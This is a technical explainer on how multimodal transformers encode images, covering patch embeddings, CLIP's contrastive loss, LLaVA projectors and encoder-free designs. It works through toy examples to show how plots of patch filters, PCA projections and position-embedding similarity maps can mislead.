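# Visualising image inputs in multimodal transformers: patch filters, the modality gap and distorted joint-space plots

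## What does a multimodal transformer receive when the input is an image?

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes images together with text, and sometimes sound. It works on a sequence of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, all of the same length. For text, software splits a sentence into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table that the model learned in training. Images have no such table because almost every image is new, so the model has to compute their vectors from the pixels.

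Researchers plot these vectors, and the weights that produce them, to study how a model represents images and relates them to words. Every such plot depends on where in the computation the vectors come from and on the method that reduces their hundreds or thousands of coordinates to two. A reader who is wrong about either will probably misread the plot.

### From pixels to a sequence of vectors

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), and later models adopted its way of dividing an image into patches. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in total. The ViT divides it into non-overlapping square patches, here 16 by 16 pixels each. Since 224 divided by 16 is 14, there are 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$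 gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$.

Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The next step flattens the patch by writing these numbers in a single row, always in the same order. No numbers have been lost so far (196 × 768 is still 150,528), but the row no longer shows which pixels were above or below one another. The network has to learn that from its training data.

The model then multiplies the row by a learned matrix $E$ to produce the patch embedding. $E$ has 768 rows and as many columns as the network's vectors have coordinates. Each coordinate of the patch embedding is a weighted sum of the patch's pixel values, with the weights stored in one column of $E$. Because that column has one weight per pixel value, reshaping it gives a 16 by 16 colour image, which is the patch filter for that coordinate. In the Base version of the ViT, the patch embedding also has 768 coordinates,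 but this is a coincidence. The number of pixel values follows from the patch size, while the embedding width is a design choice, and the Large and Huge versions use widths of 1,024 and 1,280.

The same matrix serves every patch, so two identical squares of blue sky from opposite corners get identical patch embeddings. Self-attention, the operation by which a transformer's vectors exchange information, takes no account of order by itself. The model therefore adds a position embedding to each patch embedding, a vector of the same length that marks the patch's place. Dosovitskiy and colleagues let the network learn one such vector per place, starting from values that carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. They also put one extra learned vector, the class token, at the head of the sequence. It belongs to no patch, and its final state serves as a summary of the image. The complete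 input is

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x^1$ to $x^N$ are the flattened patches and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position embeddings. For the photograph above the sequence has 197 vectors.

What a plot of patch vectors shows depends on where in the model they are taken. Each vector represents only its patch's content until $E_{\text{pos}}$ is added, which mixes in the patch's position. From the first layer of self-attention onwards, the vector at that position also contains information from other patches. Calling it "the vector for this patch" is still convenient, but becomes less accurate with depth.

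Smaller patches and larger images both lengthen the sequence. LLaVA-1.5, an open model widely used in research, takes a 336 × 336-pixel image in 14-pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 588 numbers each. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the model pads every input to a square before resizing it. If a photograph is twice as wide as it is high, about half of the 576 patches contain only padding, and their vectors will appear in a plot unless someone removes them.

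### Three designs

A ViT is a general-purpose image encoder that turns pixels into a vector for each patch, plus the summary vector. Multimodal models differ in how they use that output, and some recent ones don't use an encoder.

**Contrastive models** pair an image encoder with a separate text encoder. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Each encoder condenses its input into a single vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix to map it into a joint space, and scales it to length one. Training pushes the similarity between the vectors of an image and its own caption above that of mismatched pairs. Patches and words never interact inside the encoders; the model compares only the final vectors. The joint space has fewer dimensions than the image encoder's internal space. *PROVE* (2026) lists 768 coordinates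 per patch and 512 in the text embedding for CLIP's ViT-B/16 (Base size, 16-pixel patches), and 1,024 against 768 for the larger ViT-L/14.

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write one. For that, developers attach an image encoder to a **language model**. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the first LLaVA by running an image through CLIP's ViT-L/14, taking the grid of patch vectors $Z$ from around its last layer, and multiplying them by a learned matrix $W$:

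$$H = W \cdot Z$$

The matrix is the projector, and the columns of $H$ are the image tokens. They have the same length as the language model's word embeddings, which is the only requirement of the input format. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write the input as one list, $[p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$, where the image tokens $p$ come before the word embeddings $e$. The language model processes this list as it would process text.

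The first stage of LLaVA's training changed only the projector matrix $W$, while the encoder and language model stayed frozen. Training on 595,000 captioned images taught the projector to produce vectors that led the language model to the right caption. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5 and found that it did better. The 7-billion-parameter version turns each image into 576 tokens of 4,096 coordinates (*How Vision Becomes Language*, 2026).

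The number of image tokens can differ from the number of patches. InternVL3.5 divides a 448 × 448 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, then merges each 2 × 2 block into one token, so the language model receives 256 tokens rather than 1,024.

It is unclear how much the projector learns. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that training on 10 to 20 per cent of the usual 558,000 image–caption pairs gave most of the benefit. They also trained two projectors on different datasets from the same starting weights, and blends of the two worked as well as either one. When two projectors started from different random weights, each had a captioning score of about 80, but an equal blend of them scored 0.7. They interpret these results to mean that the projector moves visual vectors into a region that the language model can use, and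 that many different solutions work. If so, an image token's exact position in a plot depends partly on chance in training, and a second model built the same way might show a different arrangement.

**Encoder-free models** feed patches straight into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, note that most multimodal language models still build on a pretrained encoder. A prominent exception is the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It takes patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each of 6,912 numbers, and turns them into input vectors with one matrix multiplication. It then adds an embedding of each patch's two-dimensional coordinates and normalises the result. The vectors have only 3,840 numbers, so this matrix, unlike the ViT-Base one, must discard some information. The larger sister models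 keep an encoder of 550 million parameters, which cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and then pools its outputs in blocks of 3 × 3. One image token therefore stands for a 48-pixel square in both cases, but in the sister models it has gone through 27 layers of processing before it reaches the language model.

Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes the language model as taking over the visual processing, and Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. They passed 797 photographs through the model with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones, and compared the image vectors layer by layer. The caption made almost no difference up to layer 12 of 48, but after that the vectors diverged quickly. The early layers thus behave much like a separate image encoder, although the model was built without one.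 Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines Lab, also keeps its image vectors nearly independent of the caption through its first ten layers. It passes each 40-pixel patch through a small four-layer network instead of a single matrix. No single set of pixel weights therefore determines a coordinate of the result, so the model has no patch filters in the strict sense.

The evidence is mixed on whether dropping the encoder makes a model worse. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that encoder-free models did worse on visual understanding, even with extra parameters to match the encoder's. Chen and colleagues compared eleven model sizes and found that, at the largest training budget they fitted, the encoder-free design needed about 1.6 times the computation to reach the same loss on multimodal data. This gap shrank with scale, and their fitted curves cross at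 roughly $10^{22}$ operations, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. The crossing is an extrapolation, and they expect it to come much later for tasks that depend on perception, such as captioning and reading text in images.

### Three vectors, three plots

These designs produce three vectors that people plot, and papers do not always distinguish between them. The table gives their sizes for CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels and for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses that encoder.

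| Vector | What it is | Number per image | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | Input to the image encoder | 576 | 1,024 |
| Image token | Input to the language model | 576 | 4,096 |
| Joint-space embedding | Output of the contrastive model's image encoder | 1 | 768 |

Patch embeddings are inputs to the encoder, projected image tokens are inputs to the language model, and joint-space embeddings are outputs. Each needs its own plot because they usually have different numbers of coordinates, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates are unrelated. For example, the patch embeddings of ViT-B/16 and the joint-space embeddings of ViT-L/14 both have 768 coordinates, but coordinate 5 of one has nothing to do with coordinate 5 of the other.

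The three kinds of vector also differ in which text vectors they can usefully be plotted with. A joint-space embedding belongs with the outputs of the text encoder, since training compares the two directly. Image tokens belong with the language model's word embeddings, because both enter the network together. Patch embeddings in a ViT have no counterpart in text. LLaVA takes its visual vectors from the patch grid and never uses CLIP's joint-space embedding, so any separation between images and texts in a plot of CLIP's joint space is not evidence about where LLaVA's image tokens lie. In Gemma 4 12B, the patch embedding is itself the image token, once it has its position and normalisation. The only visual processing behind these tokens is one matrix, so plotting them against LLaVA's tokens would compare nearly raw patches with vectors that have already passed through a vision encoder.

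### Cosine similarity, the unit sphere and centroids

Contrastive models compare vectors by direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up) divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Multiplying either vector by ten doesn't change the cosine.

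If length is irrelevant one may as well fix it. Dividing each vector by its own length puts all of them on the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. In two dimensions this is a circle, and in CLIP's smaller joint space it is the corresponding surface in 512 dimensions. The two vectors above become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their dot product is now the cosine itself. Ordinary distance on the sphere carries the same information, through the identity

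$$\|x - y\|^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(x, y))$$

Here the squared distance is 0.08 and the distance is about 0.28. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which named the separation of image and text embeddings the modality gap, gives $2(1-\cos)$ as the Euclidean distance, but this is the squared distance. Converting between published cosines and distances therefore requires checking which one a paper means.

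Intuition from two dimensions is also misleading for cosine similarity. Two random directions on a flat page can easily have a cosine of 0.7, whereas in 512 dimensions almost all random pairs have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 in 512 dimensions is therefore far larger than random pairs typically have, even though it looks small.

The centroid of a set of vectors is their average, coordinate by coordinate. The centroid of vectors on the unit sphere generally lies inside the sphere, and it gets closer to the origin as the vectors spread out. The centroid of the two vectors above is (0.7, 0.7), which has a length of 0.99 because the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Centroid distance, the distance between the centroids of the image and text embeddings, is the most common single measure of how far apart the two groups are.

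### The contrastive loss and its temperature

A loss is the quantity that training reduces. The one behind CLIP goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which called it InfoNCE, and *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes it as the standard contrastive objective. It turns learning into a multiple-choice test: given one image, pick its caption from a batch. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $x_i$ the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption, both on the unit sphere, the image-to-text half reads

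$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The product $x_i \cdot y_i$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ with its own caption. Dividing by the temperature $\tau$ stretches or compresses the scale of similarities. The exponential makes every score positive, and the denominator sums the scores of all captions in the batch, including the right one. The fraction is the right caption's share of that total, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability. Its negative logarithm is 0 when the share is 1 and grows without limit as the share goes to 0. The outer sum averages over the images. The second half of the loss swaps the roles, comparing each caption with all images in the batch, and CLIP trains on the mean of the two halves. Its batches held 32,768 pairs, so a model that gave every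 caption equal probability would have a loss of log 32,768, or about 10.4.

To see what the temperature does, suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with the caption of a similar picture and 0.10 with an unrelated caption.

| Temperature | Share: own caption (0.30) | Share: similar (0.25) | Share: unrelated (0.10) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1% | 34.3% | 29.6% | 1.02 |
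| 0.07 | 64.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0.007 |

Every row uses the same embeddings, but the model does barely better than guessing at a temperature of 1 and nearly perfectly at 0.01. CLIP learns its temperature during training along with its other weights, starting from 0.07. Its designers capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, and Liang and colleagues report a final temperature of 1/100, which is exactly at that cap.

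The temperature also affects which wrong captions matter most, because training pushes each one away in proportion to its share. In the example, the similar caption gets 1.2 times the push of the unrelated one at temperature 1, about 8.5 times at 0.07, and more than three million times at 0.01. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) describes the resulting compromise, in which a low temperature spreads the embeddings more evenly over the sphere but also drives apart items that belong together. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) makes the same point about false negatives, such as another photograph's caption that also fits this one.

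The formula depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.5 to all three cosines in the example leaves every share unchanged. The loss can therefore come close to zero while the cosine between an image and its own caption is still 0.30, which is far from coinciding.

### Principal component analysis

The vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so they must be reduced to two to be plotted on a page. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects them onto the plane in which the points spread out most. The method can be worked through by hand with four two-dimensional points: (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4).

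PCA first subtracts the mean, here (5, 3), which leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It then finds the direction along which these points vary most. This first component is the rising diagonal, where the points sit at 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 4. The second component must be at right angles to the first, so it is the falling diagonal, where the points sit at 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, with a variance of 1. The first component therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance (4/5). The procedure is the same with more coordinates. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, in order of the variance they capture. A plot usually shows the first two.

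If we reduce the example to one dimension by keeping only the first component, the points (6, 2) and (4, 4) both land on 0. The plot shows them as one point, although they were 2.83 apart, half the distance between the two outermost points. PCA never moves points further apart, but it can hide any distance along a discarded direction. Careful plots therefore include how much of the variance their axes capture.

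A related measure is the effective dimension, which Gröger and colleagues use in their analysis of projectors. It is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in a single direction, and the full number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly across them. For the four points it is 25/17, or about 1.5. If a set of embeddings has an effective dimension of 50, two axes cannot show most of its structure, however clear the clusters look. The other two methods common in this literature, t-SNE and UMAP, are instead designed to keep each point's near neighbours close to it.

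## What do the learned patch filters look like, and what do they show?

Trained patch filters mostly show even tones, soft gradients, stripes and grids, some of them coloured. These patterns are reasonable evidence that training has shaped the layer, but weak evidence about what the model can do, because a model whose filters are pure noise can perform just as well.

### Making the picture

The simplest method is to rescale the filters' weights to a range that a screen can display, then draw each filter separately. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (2022) includes code to do this for the first 128 of the 768 filters in a ViT-B/16. Gosthipaty and Paul, who wrote it, see a "stark similarity" to the filters of convolutional networks, older image models that slide small filters across a picture.

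Single filters are partly arbitrary, however. If we rotate the axes of the embedding space, every filter changes, but all distances and angles between patch embeddings stay the same. Most published figures therefore show a decomposition of the whole set. Let $F$ be the matrix with one filter in each row (this is the patch layer's matrix $E$ turned on its side). The singular value decomposition writes it as

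$$F = \sum_k s_k\, a_k b_k^{\top}$$

Each $b_k$ is a pattern the size of a patch, each $a_k$ is a direction in the embedding space, and $s_k$ is a strength that is never negative. The patterns all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the directions. For a patch $x$, the layer computes the dot product $b_k \cdot x$, which measures how much of the pattern the patch contains, multiplies it by $s_k$, and adds the result to the embedding along $a_k$. The figure shows the patterns with the largest strengths, reshaped into small colour images. Rotating the embedding space changes only the $a_k$, so the images stay the same. The sign of each pattern is arbitrary, so a pattern that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom is the same component as its negative.

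Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted the top principal components of the 1,024 filters, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ViT-L/32. They wrote that the components "resemble plausible basis functions" for describing the small-scale detail of a patch with a few numbers. Basis functions are standard patterns that can be added in different amounts to build other patterns, much as JPEG builds each 8 × 8 block of a photograph from 64 wave patterns. This is a cautious interpretation, based on how the components look, and it concerns pixels within a single patch, not objects.

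### A layer with two filters

A toy layer shows what the decomposition recovers. Suppose that patches are 2 × 2 pixels in grey, written as four numbers with the top row first, and that the layer has two filters:

$$f_1 = \frac{(2,2,1,1)}{\sqrt2}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{(1,1,2,2)}{\sqrt2}$$

On a fixed grey scale both look like blurred gradients, one brighter at the top and the other brighter at the bottom. It would be natural to conclude that the layer mainly detects the contrast between top and bottom. Now take two patterns of length one, the even tone $m = (1,1,1,1)/2$ and the top–bottom contrast $e = (1,1,-1,-1)/2$. The dot product of $f_1$ with $m$ is $3/\sqrt2$ and with $e$ it is $1/\sqrt2$. For $f_2$ the figures are $3/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$. Hence

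$$f_1 = \frac{3m + e}{\sqrt2}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{3m - e}{\sqrt2}$$

The decomposition returns $m$ with strength 3 and $e$ with strength 1, so the layer responds three times as strongly to overall brightness as to the contrast that both pictures suggest.

Display settings can hide this. The code by Gosthipaty and Paul rescales each filter separately, so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This turns both $f_1$ and $e$ into (1, 1, 0, 0), so the picture no longer shows the dominant even tone in $f_1$. The rescaling also gives a filter with tiny weights the same contrast as one with large weights.

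Ordinary PCA of the filters causes a similar problem, because it subtracts the average filter first. Here the average is $3m/\sqrt2$. Subtracting it leaves only $e/\sqrt2$ and $-e/\sqrt2$, so PCA finds $e$ and misses $m$. The blog post *Vision Transformer*, which recreates the ViT figure, uses PCA this way, keeps 28 components and rescales each one for display. The subtraction probably matters less in a real layer, where positive and negative filters largely cancel in the average, and running the decomposition with and without it is an easy check. A figure should also show the strength of each pattern, since equally vivid tiles hide the differences.

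### Strength in the weights and variance in the images

The strength $s_k$ depends only on the weights, but a component's contribution to real patch embeddings also depends on how much its pattern varies from patch to patch. If the amount of pattern $b_k$ has variance $v_k$ across a set of patches, the embeddings have variance $s_k^2 v_k$ along $a_k$.

Suppose that in a set of photographs the amount of $m$ has variance 100 and the amount of $e$ has variance 4. The embeddings then have variance 9 × 100 = 900 along one direction and 1 × 4 = 4 along the other, so brightness accounts for 99.6 per cent of the total. If someone first adjusts every patch to the same brightness, the variance of $m$ drops to zero and $e$ accounts for all the variance in the embeddings, even though the weights haven't changed. A PCA plot of the weights therefore can't replace a PCA plot of the patch embeddings, or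 vice versa.

Some recent models make such an adjustment inside the network. Hugging Face's *Train Your Own Encoder-Free VLM in $100* describes the input layer of the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B, which normalises each flattened patch both before and after the matrix multiplication. Chen and colleagues adapted the same sequence for their encoder-free models. Normalising means subtracting the patch's average value and dividing by its spread, so the toy patches (6, 6, 4, 4) and (9, 9, 1, 1) both become (1, 1, −1, −1) before they reach the matrix. It also makes an evenly white patch and an evenly black one identical to each other. A drawing of the matrix would not show this normalisation, so a strong even-tone component in the drawing could have almost no effect on the model's output.

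### When the layer loses pixels

A pattern with strength zero has no effect on the embedding. The toy layer has four inputs but only two outputs, so two patterns must have strength zero. These are the left–right contrast and the checkerboard. The striped patch (8, 2, 8, 2) and the even patch (5, 5, 5, 5) therefore get identical embeddings, with both coordinates equal to $30/\sqrt2$, so no later layer can recover the difference. In general, a layer with $n$ inputs and $m < n$ outputs loses at least $n - m$ independent patterns.

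| Patch layer | Numbers per patch | Embedding coordinates | Patterns lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 588 | 1,024 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-S/16 (Small) | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-L/32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6,912 | 3,840 | 3,072 |

The zeros in the last column are minimums. A 768 × 768 matrix preserves everything only if all its strengths are above zero, and with rounding and noise, a strength very close to zero also amounts to a loss.

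ViT-L/32 loses two thirds of the possible patterns, but this probably does less harm than the fraction suggests. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on 16 × 16 colour patches from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that 8 of the 768 directions held 90 per cent of the variance. When they rebuilt a picture of a mountain from those eight, its shape was still recognisable, and further directions restored the texture. A layer that keeps a well-chosen third of the patterns can therefore keep nearly all the variance, though it may still lose important details that contribute very little variance, such as the thin strokes that distinguish two letters.

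### Comparison with noise and with photographs

The filters of an untrained layer look like coloured static, and so do the components of their decomposition, so smooth, regular components are good evidence that training has changed the weights. The strengths of the components give a more exact test. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) analysed the patch layer of Qwen3.8, a recent multimodal model with a separate encoder, and found an effective rank of 241.8 out of a possible 768. Effective rank here is an entropy-based estimate of how many components share the total strength. In that layer and in a merging layer at the end of the encoder, the top 25 to 30 per cent of the components held 90 per cent of the energy (the sum of squared strengths). Random matrix theory predicts that a matrix of the patch layer's shape, filled with independent random numbers, would need about 60 per cent of its components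 to reach the same share, so training has clearly concentrated the energy in fewer components.

The more demanding comparison is with PCA of photographic patches, which uses no network. Because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, PCA gives an even tone first, then soft gradients, then finer and finer waves. These look much like the components of trained filters, so such patterns in a figure may reflect only the statistics of photographs, which any layer fitted to photographs could pick up.

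One can measure the resemblance instead of judging it by eye. For each principal direction $u_i$ of the image patches, Liang, Kou and colleagues computed the gain

$$g_i = \|F u_i\|^2$$

which is the squared length of the embedding that the layer produces from that pattern. In the toy layer the gain is 9 for $m$ and 1 for $e$. They applied the measure to diffusion transformers, models that learn to generate images by removing noise from corrupted ones. They trained one model to output the clean image and another to output the difference between the clean image and the noise. The first layer has the same form in both, and it works like the patch layer of a ViT.

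| Training target | Gain on the 64 leading image directions | Gain on the 64 trailing directions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 61.5% | 0.04% |
| Image minus noise | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Equal gain everywhere, for reference | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The model that outputs clean images has a patch layer that closely follows the statistics of photographs, while the other model's layer passes all directions almost equally. The proposed explanation is that noise is spread over every direction, so a model that has to reproduce it can't filter any of them out. However, the second model also failed at its task, with an FID (a measure of image quality in which lower is better) of 139.83 against 10.19 for the first. Three other designs predict the same difference as the second model but give the noisy pixels a separate path to the output. They reach FID scores between 6 and 14, and their patch layers again favour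 the leading image directions. This supports the explanation and counts against the idea that the second model's layer treats directions almost equally merely because the model trained poorly. A picture of the filters therefore reflects the training target as well as the images.

### Comparison across training methods

Filters also differ between image encoders trained for recognition. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) trained some models on ImageNet with DeiT III, a recipe that uses class labels, and others with DINOv2, which uses none. They drew the top 16 components for each type of filter. DINOv2 seemed to produce more high-frequency patterns (fine stripes and grids), and DeiT III gave clearer ones. The filters they drew come from models whose filters must respond predictably when the image is rotated or mirrored, but the researchers say that the filters of the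 ordinary DeiT III and DINOv2 models also look different from each other.

This is a visual impression, not a measurement, and the two training recipes differ in more than their use of labels, so the cause is unknown. It also doesn't show that DINOv2 uses fine detail more. Fine patterns vary little in photographs, and a layer may give them large weights only to bring them up to the level of other patterns. The gain measure above, shown alongside the image variance, would allow a better comparison.

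Comparing strengths between models also requires a common pixel scale. Gosthipaty and Paul note that the original ViT takes pixel values between −1 and 1, while DeiT and DINO, the predecessors of these two recipes, take values divided by the standard deviation of each colour in ImageNet. So the same weight has about 2.2 times as much effect per unit of brightness in DeiT as in the original ViT.

### Random filters and convolutions

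One way to test whether the trained patterns are essential is to train a model without them. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) did this for a different reason, to stabilise training. The paper introduced MoCo v3, which trains an image encoder without labels by matching two altered views of the same photograph. During training, the gradients (which determine how each weight changes) jumped suddenly, first in the patch layer and tens of steps later in the last layers. The researchers therefore froze the patch layer at its random starting values and trained everything else.

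Freezing the patch filters at random values raised the accuracy of a simple linear classifier trained on the finished encoder's outputs by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at three increasing learning rates. Freezing also helped three other methods, by 0.8 points for SimCLR, 1.3 for BYOL and 0.6 for SwAV. After longer training, a ViT-B with random filters reached 76.5 per cent on ImageNet, even though a plot of its filters would show only random noise.

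The explanation in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* is that a random matrix from 768 numbers to 768 should preserve the information in the patch, so later layers can learn to work with the scrambled coordinates. This can't be the full explanation, because ViT-S also used a random projection and still reached 72.5 per cent, even though its 384 coordinates lose at least half of the patterns. It probably also works because most image variance lies in a few directions, and a random projection to 384 dimensions will almost certainly preserve the differences along any eight directions.

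Freezing the patch layer made training steadier but did not eliminate the instability, and part of the gain comes from avoiding failures that a better optimiser might also avoid. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) repeated the method with a smaller model, ViT-Tiny, found that instability was not the main problem there, and got higher accuracy with a learned patch layer than with a frozen one. ViT-Tiny has only 192 coordinates, so a random projection discards more information, which may be why learning the layer helps. Replacing a trained model's filters with random ones would also wreck the model, because its later layers have adapted to the coordinates they were trained with.

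The standard patch layer is a convolution whose filter moves a full patch at each step. Other experiments replaced it with a stack of small, overlapping filters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built hybrids in which a convolutional network processes the image first and the transformer takes its patches from the result. The hybrids did slightly better than plain ViTs when trained with little compute, but the difference disappeared for larger models. In plain ViTs, some early attention heads (units that determine which patches exchange information) attend only to nearby patches. This was less pronounced in the hybrids, and the researchers suggest that these heads do the work of early convolutional layers. If so, the patch filters show only the first step of a plain ViT's low-level visual processing, and attention carries out the next steps.

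### From filters to abilities

The boldest claim based on filter pictures is that single filters detect objects. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) multiplied each weight of a filter by the pixel value beneath it and displayed the products as an image. They concluded that filter 714 of a ViT responds to elephants and fishes, and filter 732 to dogs and cats. They argued that 16 × 16 filters are powerful enough for this, unlike the much smaller ones in convolutional networks.

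The method doesn't support the conclusion. An elephant remains visible in the products because it is visible in the pixels, but the model keeps only the sum of the 768 products, one number per patch. That number is linear in the pixels, so if we measure brightness from mid-grey, a photographic negative flips its sign (apart from a constant). A filter that gives a large positive number for a pale dog on a dark lawn gives a large negative one for a dark dog on a pale lawn, whereas a dog detector should respond to both.

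In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) took images of 31 concepts, averaged each model's vectors over all patches of an image, and trained a linear classifier to name the concept from the average. A filter that responded more to dogs than to elephants on average would have helped this classifier. Random guessing would be correct 3.2 per cent of the time.

| Encoder-free model | Accuracy at the patch layer's output | Best accuracy in a deeper layer |
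|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.4% | 95.5% |
| Fuyu | 9.7% | 91.3% |
| EVE | 23.5% | 92.6% |

Almost all of the information about objects becomes readable only after the patch layer. Average colour could explain part of the small margin over guessing. The low figures make it unlikely that single filters act as object detectors. The full set of vectors could still contain the information, because averaging discards the arrangement of the patches. These models also differ from the ViT that Nguyen and colleagues examined.

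Qwen3.8's patch layer preserves fine detail, so it would also be wrong to infer from its concentrated strengths that it blurs the image. *ResVision* tested this by training linear decoders to reconstruct regions of 32 × 32 pixels, the area that one of the model's image tokens covers. From the patch layer's output, the decoders recovered even the finest stripes that pixels can represent. A weak component is still recoverable, as $e$ is in the toy layer. From the full encoder's output, reconstruction fell below the chosen threshold for stripes closer together than about 42 pixels.

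A second test used two striped patterns with a period of 16 pixels, identical except that light and dark were swapped. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.42 after the patch layer and 0.93 at the end of the encoder, where the model hardly distinguished them. Fine detail reaches this model but fades in later layers, and drawings of the patch filters can't show this. Gemma 4 12B shows the same trend more weakly. When Ogata and Nakashima removed the fine detail from 60 images, the arrangement of the image vectors changed about twice as much in the first layer as in the last.

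A model can also receive every pixel and still read text poorly. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, the encoder-free models trail those with an encoder most clearly on reading text and charts, which depends on fine detail. Their patch layer maps the 588 numbers in each patch to a vector more than three times as long, which is long enough to hold them all. The deficit therefore more likely comes from how the models process the pixels after that layer.

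## What do position embeddings and maps of patch vectors show?

Patch filters act on one patch at a time, so drawings of them don't show where patches lie or which ones belong together. Researchers draw similarity maps of a model's position embeddings to see how it represents location, and colour each patch according to its vector to see how the model groups patches into objects. The colour maps are harder to interpret, because location and a few abnormally long vectors can both produce patterns that look like objects.

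### Similarity maps

Each cell of a similarity map shows the cosine similarity between the position embedding of one chosen patch and that of the patch in that cell. Each patch position has its own small map, or tile. Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew the tiles for ViT-L/32, which cuts a 224-pixel image into 7 rows of 7 patches, so their figure has 49 tiles with 49 cells each.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reports that nearby patches tend to have similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. With larger grids, the similarity sometimes rises and falls in waves.

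A simple construction produces all these patterns. Suppose that each position embedding is the sum of a row vector $a_r$ and a column vector $b_c$, all of length one, with every row vector at right angles to every column vector. Then

$$\cos(p_{r,c},\, p_{r',c'}) = \frac{a_r \cdot a_{r'} + b_c \cdot b_{c'}}{2}$$

If adjacent rows have a cosine of 0.5 and rows further apart have a cosine of 0, and the same goes for columns, the tile for the centre of a 5 × 5 grid looks like this:

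| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Row 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Row 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Similarity falls with distance, and the centre's row and column form a cross. A wave pattern appears if $b_c = (\cos \omega c, \sin \omega c)$, because then $b_c \cdot b_{c'} = \cos \omega(c - c')$, which returns to 1 when $c$ and $c'$ are one wavelength apart. Learned embeddings need not have exactly this form, but the example shows that a simple form is enough to produce these patterns.

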